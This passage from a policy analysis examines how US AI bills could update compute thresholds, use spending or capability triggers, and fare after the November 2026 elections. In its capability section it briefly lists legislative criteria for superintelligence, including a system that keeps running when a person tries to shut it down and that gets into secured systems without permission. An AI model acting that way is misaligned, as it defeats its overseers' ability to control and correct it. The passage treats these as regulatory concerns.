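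The calculation also assumes that progress continues at the same rate for small models, which some research on algorithmic efficiency gives reason to doubt. Congress should therefore set a floor, perhaps 10^25, below which the threshold could not fall without a new decision. It could also let the regulator postpone the next cut if tests showed that the newly covered models were harmless. Companies would have a strong incentive to ask for a postponement, and they hold much of the evidence. They would have to do the work of gathering it, whereas in an ordinary rulemaking the regulator has to justify every cut.

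The regulator could publish an official estimate of algorithmic progress each year, and a formula could use it to update the threshold instead of relying on a guessed rate. Unlike the size of the economy, algorithmic progress has no settled method of measurement, and existing estimates are far apart. A company at 4 × 10^25 FLOP would challenge the estimate, so the regulator might spend as long defending its method as it would have spent defending a new threshold.

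Export controls could use a moving threshold too. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025) proposed a "rolling technical threshold" for chip sales to China. It wanted to keep China dependent on American hardware while limiting its AI capabilities, and it warned against selling chips even moderately better than those China could make. This threshold would need reliable information about Chinese factories, which may be harder to get than estimates of algorithmic progress.

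### Leaving the details to technical bodies

A statute could require developers to follow whatever threshold a standards body currently publishes. The body could then lower the threshold from 10^26 to 3 × 10^25 as soon as its experts agreed. The Defense Department does something similar in its contracts, which require suppliers to follow the version of a federal cybersecurity standard that is current when the department asks for bids. But when a new version was about to come out in May 2024, the department told suppliers to stay with the old one, because an automatic change would have caught them unprepared.

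This is harder to do in a regulation. Federal Register rules let an agency adopt only a particular edition of an outside standard, so it has to amend its regulation to adopt the next one. Congress could override this for compute thresholds. If the body were private, companies could object that Congress had given power over them to an organization that voters don't control and that their competitors may help run. Courts are more willing to accept the arrangement if a government agency makes the final decision. If the body were itself a federal agency, a binding new number would probably count as a rule under the APA and require public comment unless Congress provided otherwise.

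Technical bodies could more easily set the tests that apply once a model is covered. The US House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), the June 2026 forerunner of the FRONTIER Act, would have had a Center for AI Standards and Innovation develop methods for testing AI systems, along with voluntary guidelines. Under the FRONTIER Act, the organizations that check the largest developers would choose their own tests, subject to the Under Secretary's approval. Each would have to explain how it planned to keep its tests current, and would lose its licence if new technology made its methods obsolete. The tests could then change without a new regulation. But these organizations would have no say over who is covered, so the company at 4 × 10^25 would still be outside the system.

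### Spending as a trigger

Some proposals look at the developer's finances as well as its compute. The June draft covered only developers with more than $50 million in yearly revenue. The July bill covers any developer above 10^26, but saves the expensive duties for richer ones, counting affiliates together over three years:

| Group | Revenue over three years | AI spending over three years | Main duties |
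|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Report on each new model, report serious incidents |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Also publish a safety framework, pay for a yearly audit, register |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Also hire a licensed organization for continuing checks |

These groups would make a lower compute threshold much less burdensome, which weakens one of the main objections to lowering it. If Congress cut the threshold to 3 × 10^25, a startup at 4 × 10^25 would have to publish reports on its models and disclose incidents but would not need an audit. The financial tests cannot extend the rules to more companies, however, because they apply only to companies that have already passed 10^26.

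A spending threshold could replace updates to the compute threshold only if meeting either one were enough for coverage. For example, a law could cover any developer that exceeds 10^26 operations or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research. If the company at 4 × 10^25 spent that much, the law would cover it immediately, without a new rule. The spending threshold would also count money spent on inference, distillation and experiments, which a threshold on a single training run doesn't count properly. The framework Anthropic published in June 2026 partly takes this approach. According to Baker Botts, it would cover a developer of very large models if its yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion.

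A limit on the cost of one training run works less well. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have covered only models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train. If computing per dollar grows 1.5-fold a year, a budget that buys 10^26 operations today will buy about 1.55 × 10^26 after 13 months. The dollar limit would then be equivalent to about five times the 3 × 10^25 operations that the regulator wanted.

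Spending is also a poor measure of danger. A spending trigger is best at identifying companies that can afford to comply, which may be spending billions on harmless products. It will miss the small groups that copy a dangerous capability cheaply and so make a compute threshold go out of date.

### Capability as a trigger

A law could instead name the abilities that concern lawmakers. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Crowell & Moring explain that the bill's criteria for superintelligence include the ability to speed up AI research, to get into secured systems without permission, and to keep running when a person tries to shut the system down. Representative Ro Khanna reportedly plans another bill that would prohibit models that can improve themselves until safeguards are in place.

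In the test case, a capability trigger needs no update. If a model trained with 4 × 10^25 operations has one of the listed abilities, the law covers it on the first day. The law would also cover a model that gained the ability through further training or more compute at inference.

But somebody has to test the model, and the result comes after training, when the developer may already be using it or someone may have stolen it. Developers would also find it hard to know in advance whether the law applied to them. Ordinary coding assistants speed up AI research to some extent, so a regulator would have to set a threshold for the speedup, and that threshold could also need updating.

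Vague criteria are especially risky in a law with criminal penalties, because courts can refuse to enforce such a law if it doesn't give people fair warning. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that the Sanders and Casar bills carry sentences of up to 20 years and would pause systems trained on more than 10^25 operations until a federal review process is running. The pause would therefore cover the company at 4 × 10^25 from the start, but it would also stop many models that nobody has shown to be dangerous.

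A regulator could use compute to decide which developers must report, and capability tests to decide which of them take on expensive duties. Developers above a low threshold, such as 10^25, would file a short report, and the regulator could order tests on any model that looked worrying. The company at 4 × 10^25 would already be filing reports, so the regulator could order tests without first completing a rulemaking. The reporting threshold would still need updating after a couple of years. The regulator would also need enough skilled staff to read the reports and run the tests, and clear power from Congress to order them.

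### The bills after the November 2026 elections

None of these federal bills had become law by early December 2026. Obernolte had hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a full House vote in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). By mid-November the bill had 11 co-sponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by 3 January 2027 expires, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

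Democrats won majorities in both chambers, so Obernolte's party will no longer decide which bills reach the House floor. Lau and colleagues put the new Senate at 56 to 44, which leaves Democrats four votes short of the 60 they would normally need to end debate on a bill. President Trump could also veto the bill, and neither majority is large enough to override him without Republican votes. Creating a new regulator therefore still requires support from both parties.

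Politico reported in November that Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes. Her version would expand incident reporting and add audits for AI systems that help build their successors. None of the reported changes would let the Under Secretary lower the compute threshold.

The bills' treatment of state law could still affect how quickly thresholds change. The July bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas it covers, including safety disclosures and outside audits. Trahan's office named California's SB 53 as one of the laws the bill was aimed at. Trahan's new version would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one. California could then lower its threshold to 3 × 10^25 while the federal threshold stayed at 10^26, and a company that wanted to do business in California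 would have to comply with the lower threshold.
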